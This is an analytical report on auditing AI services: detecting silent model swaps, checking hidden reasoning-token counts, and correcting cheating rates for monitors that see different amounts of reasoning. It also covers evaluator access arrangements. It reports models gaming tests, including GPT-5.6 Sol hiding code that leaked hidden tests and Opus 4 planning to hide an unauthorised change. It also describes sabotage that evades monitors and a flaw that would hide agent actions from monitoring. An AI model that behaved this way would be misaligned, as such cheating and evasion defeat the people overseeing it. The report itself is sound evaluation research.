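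A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why they differ or whether the service is worse. On a set of programming problems, the MMD between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also found large distances between genuine copies of the same model, including one on the reputable host Together AI. In its experiments, the test's sensitivity stayed below 20% when a quantised version replaced a small model for some requests. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a host has not made small changes.

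### Tracking the logprobs of one token

Regular monitoring with Model Equality Testing takes many long answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* offers a cheaper method for services that return logprobs. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the logprobs of the most likely tokens. The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the server processes each one alongside other customers' requests. The tester therefore repeats the request, ten times in the main experiment, and averages each token's logprob. Later, the tester does the same again and compares the averages:

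$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here n is the number of tokens that appeared, and ā<sub>i</sub> is the average logprob of token i in the first or second set. Shuffling the responses again shows how large S could be by chance.

The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by training them further, adding noise or removing weights. They compared their method with Model Equality Testing and with repeated accuracy checks on 100 algebra questions from MMLU. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

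| Method | Output it needs | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log Probability Tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 0.67 | $146 |

The lead over the MMLU questions could be due to chance, but the difference in cost is very large. Log Probability Tracking could also reliably detect the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while Model Equality Testing needed half of them to be removed.

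The researchers used the method to monitor 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. They suspected no changes in the 19 OpenAI services and one in xAI's 14. They could not confirm the changes. Two of the hosts they contacted would not share details, and two did not reply.

The method works only on services that return logprobs, and 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter did. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin asks companies to provide logprobs at least for open-weight models and models behind the frontier, where he sees no threat of model theft.

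### B3IT and silent redirects

Chauvin and colleagues later developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method for services that return only text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer. At temperature 0, a model normally gives the same first token every time. With a tie, tiny variations on the server decide the result, so both tokens appear over repeated requests. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

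The tester finds these prompts by sending many very short inputs three times each and keeping those that don't always produce the same first token. The tester then samples five of them 50 times each as a reference, and three times each at every later check. If the model has not changed and a prompt's two possible first tokens are equally likely, all three samples will match a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens for all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

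In tests on altered open models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight.

One of these matched a public announcement. On 29 January 2026, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many parameters. Scripts that used the old name kept working, so a tester who had not read the announcement might have mistaken a jump in the score for leakage. The switch could also have invalidated a test that relied on recent questions, because the old model could not have trained on a benchmark published in early 2025, but its replacement could have.

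B3IT is poorly suited to the leading commercial models because it needs temperature 0 and access to the first token the model generates. According to Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject requests that set the temperature, and Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers. The method failed on Amazon's versions of gpt-oss because the API hid their reasoning, and hidden reasoning would probably be an obstacle on Claude too.

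Other text-only methods compare a reseller with the vendor's own API. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, and detected all 155 substitutions tested, with no false alarms in 16 controls. With so few controls, a method with a 10% false-positive rate would still produce no false alarms almost one time in five. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) reports high detection rates across 240 pairs of models, using 250 requests per audit. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for resellers that replace the model for only some requests, by searching for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give. These methods can expose a dishonest reseller, but they use the vendor's API as the reference. If the vendor changes the model, the reseller's answers will change too and still match the vendor's.

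### Auditing hidden reasoning tokens

Token counts are often the only measure of how much a model reasoned, but they come from the vendor, which charges for those tokens. Wang, Sun and colleagues developed PALACE to check them. It works as follows:

1. The vendor supplies a set of example questions with the model's full reasoning and answers.
2. The auditor trains a small language model to predict the length of the reasoning from the question and answer alone.
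3. A tester gives this model a new question, the answer from the API and the reported token count.
4. If the reported count is too far from the prediction, PALACE flags it.

The researchers tested PALACE on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its output, whose true lengths they knew. These are the results for one version, built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Subject | Predictions within 33% of the true count | Average error | Error in the total |
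|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 87% | 18% | 6% |
| Mathematics | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Programming | 60% | 35% | 6% |
| Medicine | 59% | 34% | 14% |

PALACE is too inaccurate to check single answers. A tester who flagged every mathematics count more than 33% from the prediction would flag nearly 40% of correct counts. Errors partly cancel out over many questions, so the totals are more useful for checking a bill. But a much simpler program that used only the lengths of the question and answer had errors of 1% to 2% in the totals. Wang, Sun and colleagues suspect this simpler program had learned the typical length for each dataset, in which case it might do worse on new material.

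Outside testers can't currently use PALACE on the leading closed models without the vendor's help, because its training examples must include the raw reasoning that these vendors withhold. But a vendor that wanted to overstate its token counts could supply misleading examples.

Even an accurate token count shows only how much text the model generated. A model that has memorized an answer can write 3,000 tokens of working, and Epoch AI saw models occasionally repeat the same passage until they reached the token limit. A very low count on a hard problem is more suspicious, but the problem may have been easy for that model.

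Token counts are more informative when compared. If a model uses 300 reasoning tokens on a published problem and 3,000 on a new version that has different numbers but is no harder, it may have remembered the original. Counts vary from run to run, so the tester would need to see this pattern across many problems. The tester should also compare counts only within one model, because models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, produces more tokens than Haiku 4.5 for the same text.

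## How unequal visibility distorts scores and comparisons

Cheating rates, like token counts, are hard to compare between models. If a monitor catches most of one model's cheating and only half of another's, their measured rates will differ even if they cheat equally often. The model whose vendor returns more output may look worse because testers can see more of what it did.

### The observed cheating rate

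Suppose a model cheats in a share c of its runs. A monitor flags a share s of those runs (its sensitivity) and a share f of the honest ones (its false-positive rate). The cheating runs contribute sc to the flags. The honest runs make up 1 − c of the total and contribute f(1 − c). The observed cheating rate, o, is the sum:

$$o = sc + f(1 - c)$$

In an invented example, two models each cheat in 10% of 1,000 runs, but one vendor returns raw reasoning and the other only a summary. A monitor catches 85% of the cheating runs when it sees raw reasoning and 50% when it sees summaries. The 85% is the middle of the 80% to 90% range in METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), and the 50% is a guess.

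| | Raw-reasoning model | Summary-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 100 | 100 |
| Cheating runs flagged | 85 | 50 |
| Honest runs flagged, at 5% | 45 | 45 |
| Observed cheating rate | 13% | 9.5% |

The summary-only model would have to cheat in nearly 18% of its runs for its observed rate to reach 13%. A reader who compared the two observed rates directly could therefore prefer a model that cheats much more often.

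The bias can also go the other way. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra caught fewer violations as a monitor when it could read the reasoning. With a monitor like that, a vendor that shows more of the reasoning would look better than it should.

The same error affects test scores. Suppose both models pass 60% of their runs, 50% honestly and 10% by cheating. If the tester counts flagged runs as failures, the raw-reasoning model loses 8.5 points for cheating that the monitor caught and 2.5 points for honest passes that it wrongly flagged, leaving a score of 49%. The summary-only model loses 5 points for caught cheating and 2.5 points for wrongly flagged passes, leaving 52.5%. The 3.5-point gap comes entirely from the difference in what the tester could see.

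Having people check every flag solves only part of the problem. If they correctly clear all the honest runs, the scores become 51.5% and 55%. Both are now too high because the missed cheating still counts as success, and the gap between them is unchanged.

### Correcting the rate

A tester who knows s and f can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

$$c = \frac{o - f}{s - f}$$

For the raw-reasoning model, this gives (13 − 5) / (85 − 5), or 10%. For the summary-only model, it gives (9.5 − 5) / (50 − 5), also 10%.

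The correction is less precise when the monitor is less sensitive, because dividing by a smaller number magnifies chance variation in the observed rate. With 1,000 runs, the margin of error is about ±2.6 percentage points for the raw-reasoning model and ±4 for the summary-only model. If s and f are equal, the monitor flags honest and cheating runs equally often, so no correction is possible.

Using the wrong sensitivity can distort an estimate more than chance does. If the tester assumed 85% sensitivity for both models, the estimate for the summary-only model would be 5.6%, little more than half the true rate.

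To measure sensitivity, the tester needs runs in which the model definitely cheated, with a separate set for each vendor. A figure from one vendor's models may not apply to another's, because models differ in how they cheat, how openly they write about it, and what their APIs return. Measuring a sensitivity of 50% to within 10 points takes about 96 known cases of cheating. If the model cheats in 10% of its runs, someone would have to review nearly 1,000 runs by hand to find that many.

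When the vendor withholds reasoning, even careful reviewers will miss any cheating that left evidence only in the hidden text, because they read the same record as the monitor. The known cases will then be the more obvious ones, so the monitor will seem more sensitive than it is.

Testers can create known cases by telling a model to misbehave. In its work on monitorability, METR gave agents a main task and a side task, then showed a monitor the transcript without the side-task instructions. It set the monitor's threshold to flag 5% of runs in which the agent had only the main task. An outside tester could run a similar test through many APIs, but a model that follows instructions to misbehave may leave different evidence from one that cheats unprompted.

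Another option is to estimate the total number of cases from the overlap between two detection methods. If one method finds n₁ cases, the other finds n₂, and both find m of the same cases, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. When METR compared a model reviewer with a check for unusually high scores, they found four and three cases, with two in common. The estimate is therefore six, one more than the five that METR knew about, but these counts are far too small to rely on. The formula also assumes that the methods miss cases independently. Two methods that lack the same reasoning text will tend to miss the same cases, which makes the estimated total too low.

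### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

How testers treat cheating can matter even more than whether they detect it. In June 2026, METR (2026) published results from its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs to complete the task.

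METR runs each task six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff look for suspicious runs by hand, with language models and with keyword searches. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to rescore them. METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

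OpenAI gave METR API access to Sol's raw reasoning, which ordinary customers do not get. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of agent software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

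METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Whether cheating counts as success also changes Sol's rank. An estimate of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating counts as success, Sol is far ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

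The estimates differ so much partly because METR has few long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. At six runs each, that gives 30 runs. Suppose a model solves one of these tasks honestly once, fails honestly twice and cheats three times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the tester discards those runs, and 67% if cheating counts as success. If the model cheats in all six runs, discarding them leaves no data for that task. This happened with several of METR's most informative long tasks.

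Each treatment of the cheating runs makes an assumption about what the model could have done without cheating. Counting them as failures assumes it could not have solved the task, but a model may take a shortcut on a task it could solve. Discarding them assumes it would have done about as well in those runs as in the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when stuck. Counting them as successes assumes it would always have solved the task, which is the least plausible of the three assumptions. Any cheating that METR missed counts as success under every treatment, so even the 11.3-hour estimate could be too high.

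METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

Sol's record cheating rate may partly reflect METR's access to its reasoning. METR's time horizons page does not specify which other models' raw reasoning METR could see, so readers cannot tell how much this access matters. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, because METR's published examples involve actions that a reviewer could find in the code and tool calls, and hiding the reasoning made little difference to detecting cheating in METR's MALT tests.

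Readers can't correct the comparison because METR did not publish the cheating rate or the share of cheating its reviewers catch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what users intended in programming tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though at low absolute rates. These rates can't replace METR's missing figures, because going beyond what users intended is different from exploiting a test, and OpenAI measured it in different settings.

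METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on non-public information.

Models other than Sol also got credit for long tasks by cheating. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes runs that appeared successful but in which agents had hacked the evaluation. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models' research abilities were getting harder to measure.

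### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal alignment tests on each other's public models. These tests cover unwanted behaviour such as deception, sabotage and helping with crimes. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies used public APIs, with some of the other company's safety filters relaxed.

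*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports broad impressions instead of precise comparisons, partly because Anthropic could not run any test that required a model's private reasoning text. The researchers also had more access to Claude and more experience with it.

Bowman and colleagues' software also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage because it did not keep their reasoning from one turn to the next. In most tests, it placed tool calls in the ordinary text of the conversation instead of using OpenAI's own format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts, and the researchers were almost certain that this setup was the cause.

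Lost reasoning also complicated the results of SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded at sabotage much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues divided each model's success rate on the harmful tasks by its rate on the ordinary ones to separate the ability to hide from general competence. They concluded that most of the gap came from how well the models could work with Anthropic's software. Someone who saw only the sabotage rates might have thought OpenAI's models were much safer.

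OpenAI (2025) read Claude's reasoning and published excerpts. It found Opus 4's reasoning often harder to interpret than o3's. When o3 planned to lie, it usually stated that plan explicitly in its reasoning, while Opus 4 seemed to avoid words associated with deception even when it deceived.

This could be a real difference between the models, but the reasoning text from each may not have been equivalent. OpenAI can read o3's raw reasoning, whereas Anthropic's API normally returned summaries for the Claude 4 models, and OpenAI does not say whether it received the full text. A summariser could have softened Opus 4's wording. Any summarising did not remove all the evidence, since in one excerpt Opus 4 planned to explain its extra computing quota without admitting to an unauthorised change.

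To test for scheming, OpenAI ran each model 100 times in each of 13 simulated settings, including an impossible programming task that the model could falsely claim to have finished. Average scheming rates hardly differed between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But OpenAI had developed nearly all of the settings by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models, so the settings may have been worse at finding Claude's.

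OpenAI also found that its automatic grader made more mistakes on Anthropic's Claude models. In a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reviewing many of the errors by hand, OpenAI attributed most of the gap to the grader, which often marked answers as failures when they redirected a harmful request instead of bluntly refusing it. Claude gave more of these answers, so the grader's false-positive rate in the formula was higher for Claude. OpenAI could find these mistakes by hand because the evidence was in the answers, but hand-checking would not have helped if the evidence had been in reasoning that OpenAI couldn't read.

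### Policies for comparing vendors

Testers who lack known cases of cheating for each vendor have three main options. They can use only the outputs that every vendor returns, use the best evidence available for each model, or publish a range. The table applies these options to the invented example, in which both models really cheat in 10% of runs and have an honest pass rate of 50%. For the range, the tester assumes a sensitivity of 70% to 90% with raw reasoning and 30% to 70% with summaries.

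| Policy | Raw-reasoning model | Summary-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Common outputs: cheating rate | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Common outputs: score | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Best evidence: cheating rate | 13% | 9.5% |
| Best evidence: score | 49% | 52.5% |
| Range: cheating rate | 9.4% to 12.3% | 6.9% to 18% |
| Range: score | 47.7% to 50.6% | 42% to 53.1% |

The fairest way to rank models is to use only the outputs that all of them provide. The tester hides any extra reasoning from the monitor, so a vendor isn't penalized for providing it. OpenAI followed a similar principle in a 2025 test of whether a model acting as a mathematics tutor would give away answers. OpenAI's models accept a separate "developer message" that makes them follow such rules more reliably. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI compared the models without that message, although o3 scored above 98% with it.

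The drawback is that the least open vendor limits the outputs the monitor can use for every model. The monitor misses more cheating as a result, so both scores in the example are 2.5 points too high. A vendor could also lower every competitor's observed cheating rate by returning less from its own API. Even with the same types of output, the monitor may not be equally sensitive to cheating by each model, because one may explain its code in comments while another writes none.

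When a tester has to decide whether one particular model is safe to use, it makes sense to use the best evidence available for that model. Ignoring reasoning that shows cheating would be hard to defend, even if no other vendor provides its models' reasoning. But if testers rank models on these results, a model can rank lower because its vendor disclosed more, so a vendor that expects a published ranking has a reason to withhold its model's reasoning.

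Reporting a range gives vendors more reason to be open, because secrecy makes a model's result less certain instead of better. A vendor can improve its worst-case figure by letting testers see more. In the example, the ranges overlap, so they correctly give no basis for ranking one model above the other. However, the tester has to choose the limits for sensitivity, often with little evidence, and a vendor can dispute them or quote only the favourable end of the range. Some ranges are also too wide to be useful, such as METR's interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

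For most published comparisons, it is probably best to rank models using only the types of output available for all of them, and to report separately the result from the best evidence available for each model. This requires no new agent runs, because the tester can run the monitor twice on the same transcripts. A range is worth adding when a decision depends on the size of the difference. This approach can fail if the vendor restricts access to the evidence. OpenAI, for example, temporarily allowed AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models.

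### Missing checks and what to disclose

If testers can't run a check, they should not record it as having found nothing. Someone comparing an open-weight model with Claude would be able to run the order test for leaked questions only on the open-weight model. If that test came back positive and the report had a blank for Claude, a reader might conclude that only the open-weight model had a problem.

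The more checks testers can run on a model, the more likely they are to flag it falsely. If five independent checks each have a false-positive rate of 5%, a clean model has about a 23% chance of failing at least one. With two checks, the chance is about 10%. Testers can set a stricter threshold for each check when they run more of them, or compare models only on the checks that worked for every model.

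A report should therefore give the following information for each model:

| What to disclose | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| API route, test dates and the model name in each response | Hosts can change or replace a model without notice |
| Whether reasoning was raw, summarised or absent, and whether the monitor read it | Sensitivity may depend on it |
| Which tool calls and outputs were readable | Hosted tools can hide evidence of leaked answers |
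| The monitor, its instructions and its threshold | Another monitor might flag different runs |
| Sensitivity and false-positive rate, with the number and source of known cases | Readers can correct the observed rate or judge how uncertain it is |
| Total runs, flagged runs and cases that people confirmed | A percentage alone hides small samples and false alarms |
| Scores with cheating counted as failure, discarded and counted as success | The choice can change the ranking |
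| Each check's result: positive, negative, inconclusive or not possible | A missing check is not a clean result |
| Confidentiality terms and any review by the vendor | The vendor may have influenced what the tester could publish |

Testers who have no estimate of sensitivity for a vendor should say so in the report and present the confirmed cases as a minimum. A confidentiality agreement may prevent them from publishing some of these details, but they can still list which ones they left out.

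## Access that testers negotiate beyond the public API

A vendor can fill some of the gaps in such a report by agreeing to give the tester more than its public API returns. OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol under such an agreement, along with a version of the model that METR calls "railfree", presumably because it lacks the usual safeguards. With enough access, a tester could run every check for leakage and cheating. But the vendor decides how much access to offer, and often has a say in what the tester publishes.

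### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by what testers can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. It combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the one below. The levels were designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, so the last column of this table is an inference from what each check needs.

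| Level | Main additions | Checks for leakage or cheating |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Raw reasoning, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), versions without safety training, safety filters that testers can switch off | Monitoring with raw reasoning, comparing scores before and after a stage of training, separating refusals from failures |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Output logprobs, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the tester's own data | Comparing repeated answers with CDD, tracking changes to the model, measuring how well a detector finds a deliberate leak |
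| AL3 (white-box) | The model's internal values, details of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | The order test, CoDeC, LogProber, TRACE, looking for test questions in the training data |

AL1 alone would make cheating much easier to detect, at least where a monitor benefits from reading the reasoning. With checkpoints, testers could also run a leakage test that is impossible through a public API. If a stage of training raises a model's score by 15 points on a published benchmark but by only 3 points on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, the data for that stage probably included the published questions or something very like them.

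AL2 includes logprobs only for output tokens, so it offers less than it seems to. A tester who wants to run the order test, CoDeC or LogProber would need to ask specifically for prompt logprobs. Fine-tuning is more useful, because a tester could train a copy of the model on half of a private question set, then check whether guided completion or slot guessing identifies that half. This would measure the detector's sensitivity on the model under test instead of on a small open one.

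AL3, the fullest disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe, includes controlled querying of the training data. A tester could search for benchmark questions without receiving a copy of the data, and so may not need a statistical detector, though a simple search would miss paraphrases. According to the paper, no outside tester had tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026. Apollo Research (2026), an organization that tests models for deception, argued in May that outside testers need such access because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use.

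Even AL3 does not explicitly include the web pages that a hosted search tool retrieves. Testers checking for search-time leakage would have to request the pages separately or run the search themselves.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that logprobs can reveal details of a model's design, but think companies could offer AL2 today with existing legal and technical safeguards.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

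AI companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the Code calls "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. This matching is their own interpretation, and they warn that following best practice or the state of the art may not be enough to comply.

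The Code is most specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and UK AISI had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release.

The Code is less clear about whether outside evaluators should see a model's reasoning before release. It requires companies to give them the model's chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safety measures, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should probably get the same access before release, because the costs and security risks are similar, though a company could dispute that. Evaluators should also receive training data, test sets and past results, but only as appropriate for the risk and the method of testing.

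The Code therefore does not specify which tests justify which kinds of access. A tester who wants prompt logprobs would probably struggle to find a clause that grants them. The Code's access provisions also concern systemic risks, such as help with cyberattacks, so a tester who suspects that an ordinary mathematics benchmark has leaked may not be able to rely on them.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer

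OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that outside testers state what claim a test supports and always check for cheating, refusals, leakage, broken tasks and sandbagging. To guard against leakage, testers should use private or new tasks where possible and check whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. If they find cheating, they should report which successes they disqualified and how much the result depends on that decision. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.4, whose time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes achieved by cheating.

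The recommendations are sensible, but they require more of testers than of OpenAI. The company says it provides reasoning and other intermediate records where testers need them to assess deception, sandbagging or a model's awareness of being tested. METR and Apollo Research have had this access since GPT-5. OpenAI does not include leakage or most kinds of cheating among these purposes, even though its best evidence of leakage in SWE-bench Verified came from raw reasoning.

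Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 shows why access to a model's reasoning is useful. The researchers gave the model reason to think that a high score might block its release or lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge. It still answered correctly, which suggests that it wasn't sandbagging. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it was aware of an alignment test, compared with 0% in a control condition. Apollo couldn't have detected this from the answers alone.

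OpenAI also asks testers who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own agent software. Codex may bring out the models' best performance, but a tester who then runs Claude in different software is comparing two combinations of model and software. OpenAI recommends labelling such results as system comparisons, and using shared software to compare models under the same conditions.

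Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and don't need approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's. METR is in the third tier, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first.

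Anthropic has also let three research groups, including METR, study about 250,000 conversations with Claude through a tool designed to protect users' privacy. Anthropic reserved the right to review their work, but only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that could help people misuse Claude. Records like these might help testers check whether a model takes the same shortcuts in ordinary use as in tests.

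The evidence on Google comes from *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of a METR summary. It describes a pilot in early 2026 in which Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. Each company could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control over the report. The pilot does not commit Google to offering the same access to other testers, or to METR again.

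### Testers inside the company

In an embedded evaluation, outside testers work inside the company, usually with its equipment and some of its internal records. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how METR and Redwood Research tried this at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises their tasks, and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms. Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, in September and announced an embedded team from METR in October.

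| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Broad summary only, with redactions they could not disclose |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, plus approved staff | Four months | Two reports, in which Apollo can explain the effect of redactions |
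| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Not stated | Not stated |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, safety documents and researchers | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal values of models, including during training | Not stated | Will publish findings, though mainly working for OpenAI's researchers |
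| Faculty at Anthropic | Announced as comparable to an employee's, but more limited at first | Not stated | More limited than METR's at first |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Not stated | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |

The summer pilot involved one researcher from each organization. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used OpenAI devices that never left the building. The researchers found a flaw that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. A tester who received only that system's logs could not have seen those actions, and might not have known anything was missing. OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, and only a summary was made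 public.

METR's November agreement is probably the most relevant to cheating, because it covers a reinforcement learning run, and reinforcement learning is the stage in which the agent in OpenAI's 2025 monitoring experiment learned its shortcuts. METR can choose what to look for in the run and search for bad behaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed, but it cannot tell from one run how often the same problems occur in others.

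Apollo is looking at whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether anyone would notice. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic and Faculty were still working out the details of their agreement when Anthropic announced it, although they expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The plan includes testing how models behave and how well their safeguards hold up. The arrangement was still at an early stage by mid-October. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work.

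### Disputes over access and publication

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall well short of that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve which staff some assessors speak to and can withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

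Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She added that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who can point out what outsiders have missed. thezvi writes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and thinks Goodfire's work looks more like contract work than an assessment. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

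OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

The critics are right about the promise, because an employee who could see only one training run, or talk only to approved colleagues, would not have normal access. But checks for cheating depend more on transcripts, checkpoints and raw reasoning, which some of the agreements provide, than on Slack messages. Messages and unplanned conversations matter most for finding things the tester did not know to look for, such as a training run the company has not mentioned.

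Companies also worry that testers could take secrets to their rivals. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the negotiations describe proposals to have employees watch embedded teams and bar testers from working at two companies at once. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR for a similar reason, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR's embedded team cannot share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Customer data and legally privileged material are also off limits.

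Testers' right to publish has been harder to settle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Yet as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publications, according to Reuters' sources. Anthropic disputes that this describes all of its discussions, and its later terms for METR include no veto. OpenAI says it does not seek to approve the full text of reports, and that testers can disclose major redactions.

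### How negotiated access affects the results

Extra access can make a test of one model more reliable but comparisons less reliable. METR's team at Anthropic can look across much of the company, while its team at OpenAI will study one training run, so their findings will not be directly comparable. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR says it tried not to invite comparisons between companies' capabilities or safety.

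A tester may also get no access at all, as happened to UK AISI with Claude Mythos 5.1. A comparison of vendors should list the model as "not tested" in that case. Voluntary arrangements can also end without public explanation. According to a reader's comment under METR's risk report, METR acknowledges in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently and that it held back some unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes, but it depends on companies for access and the tokens it uses in its research.

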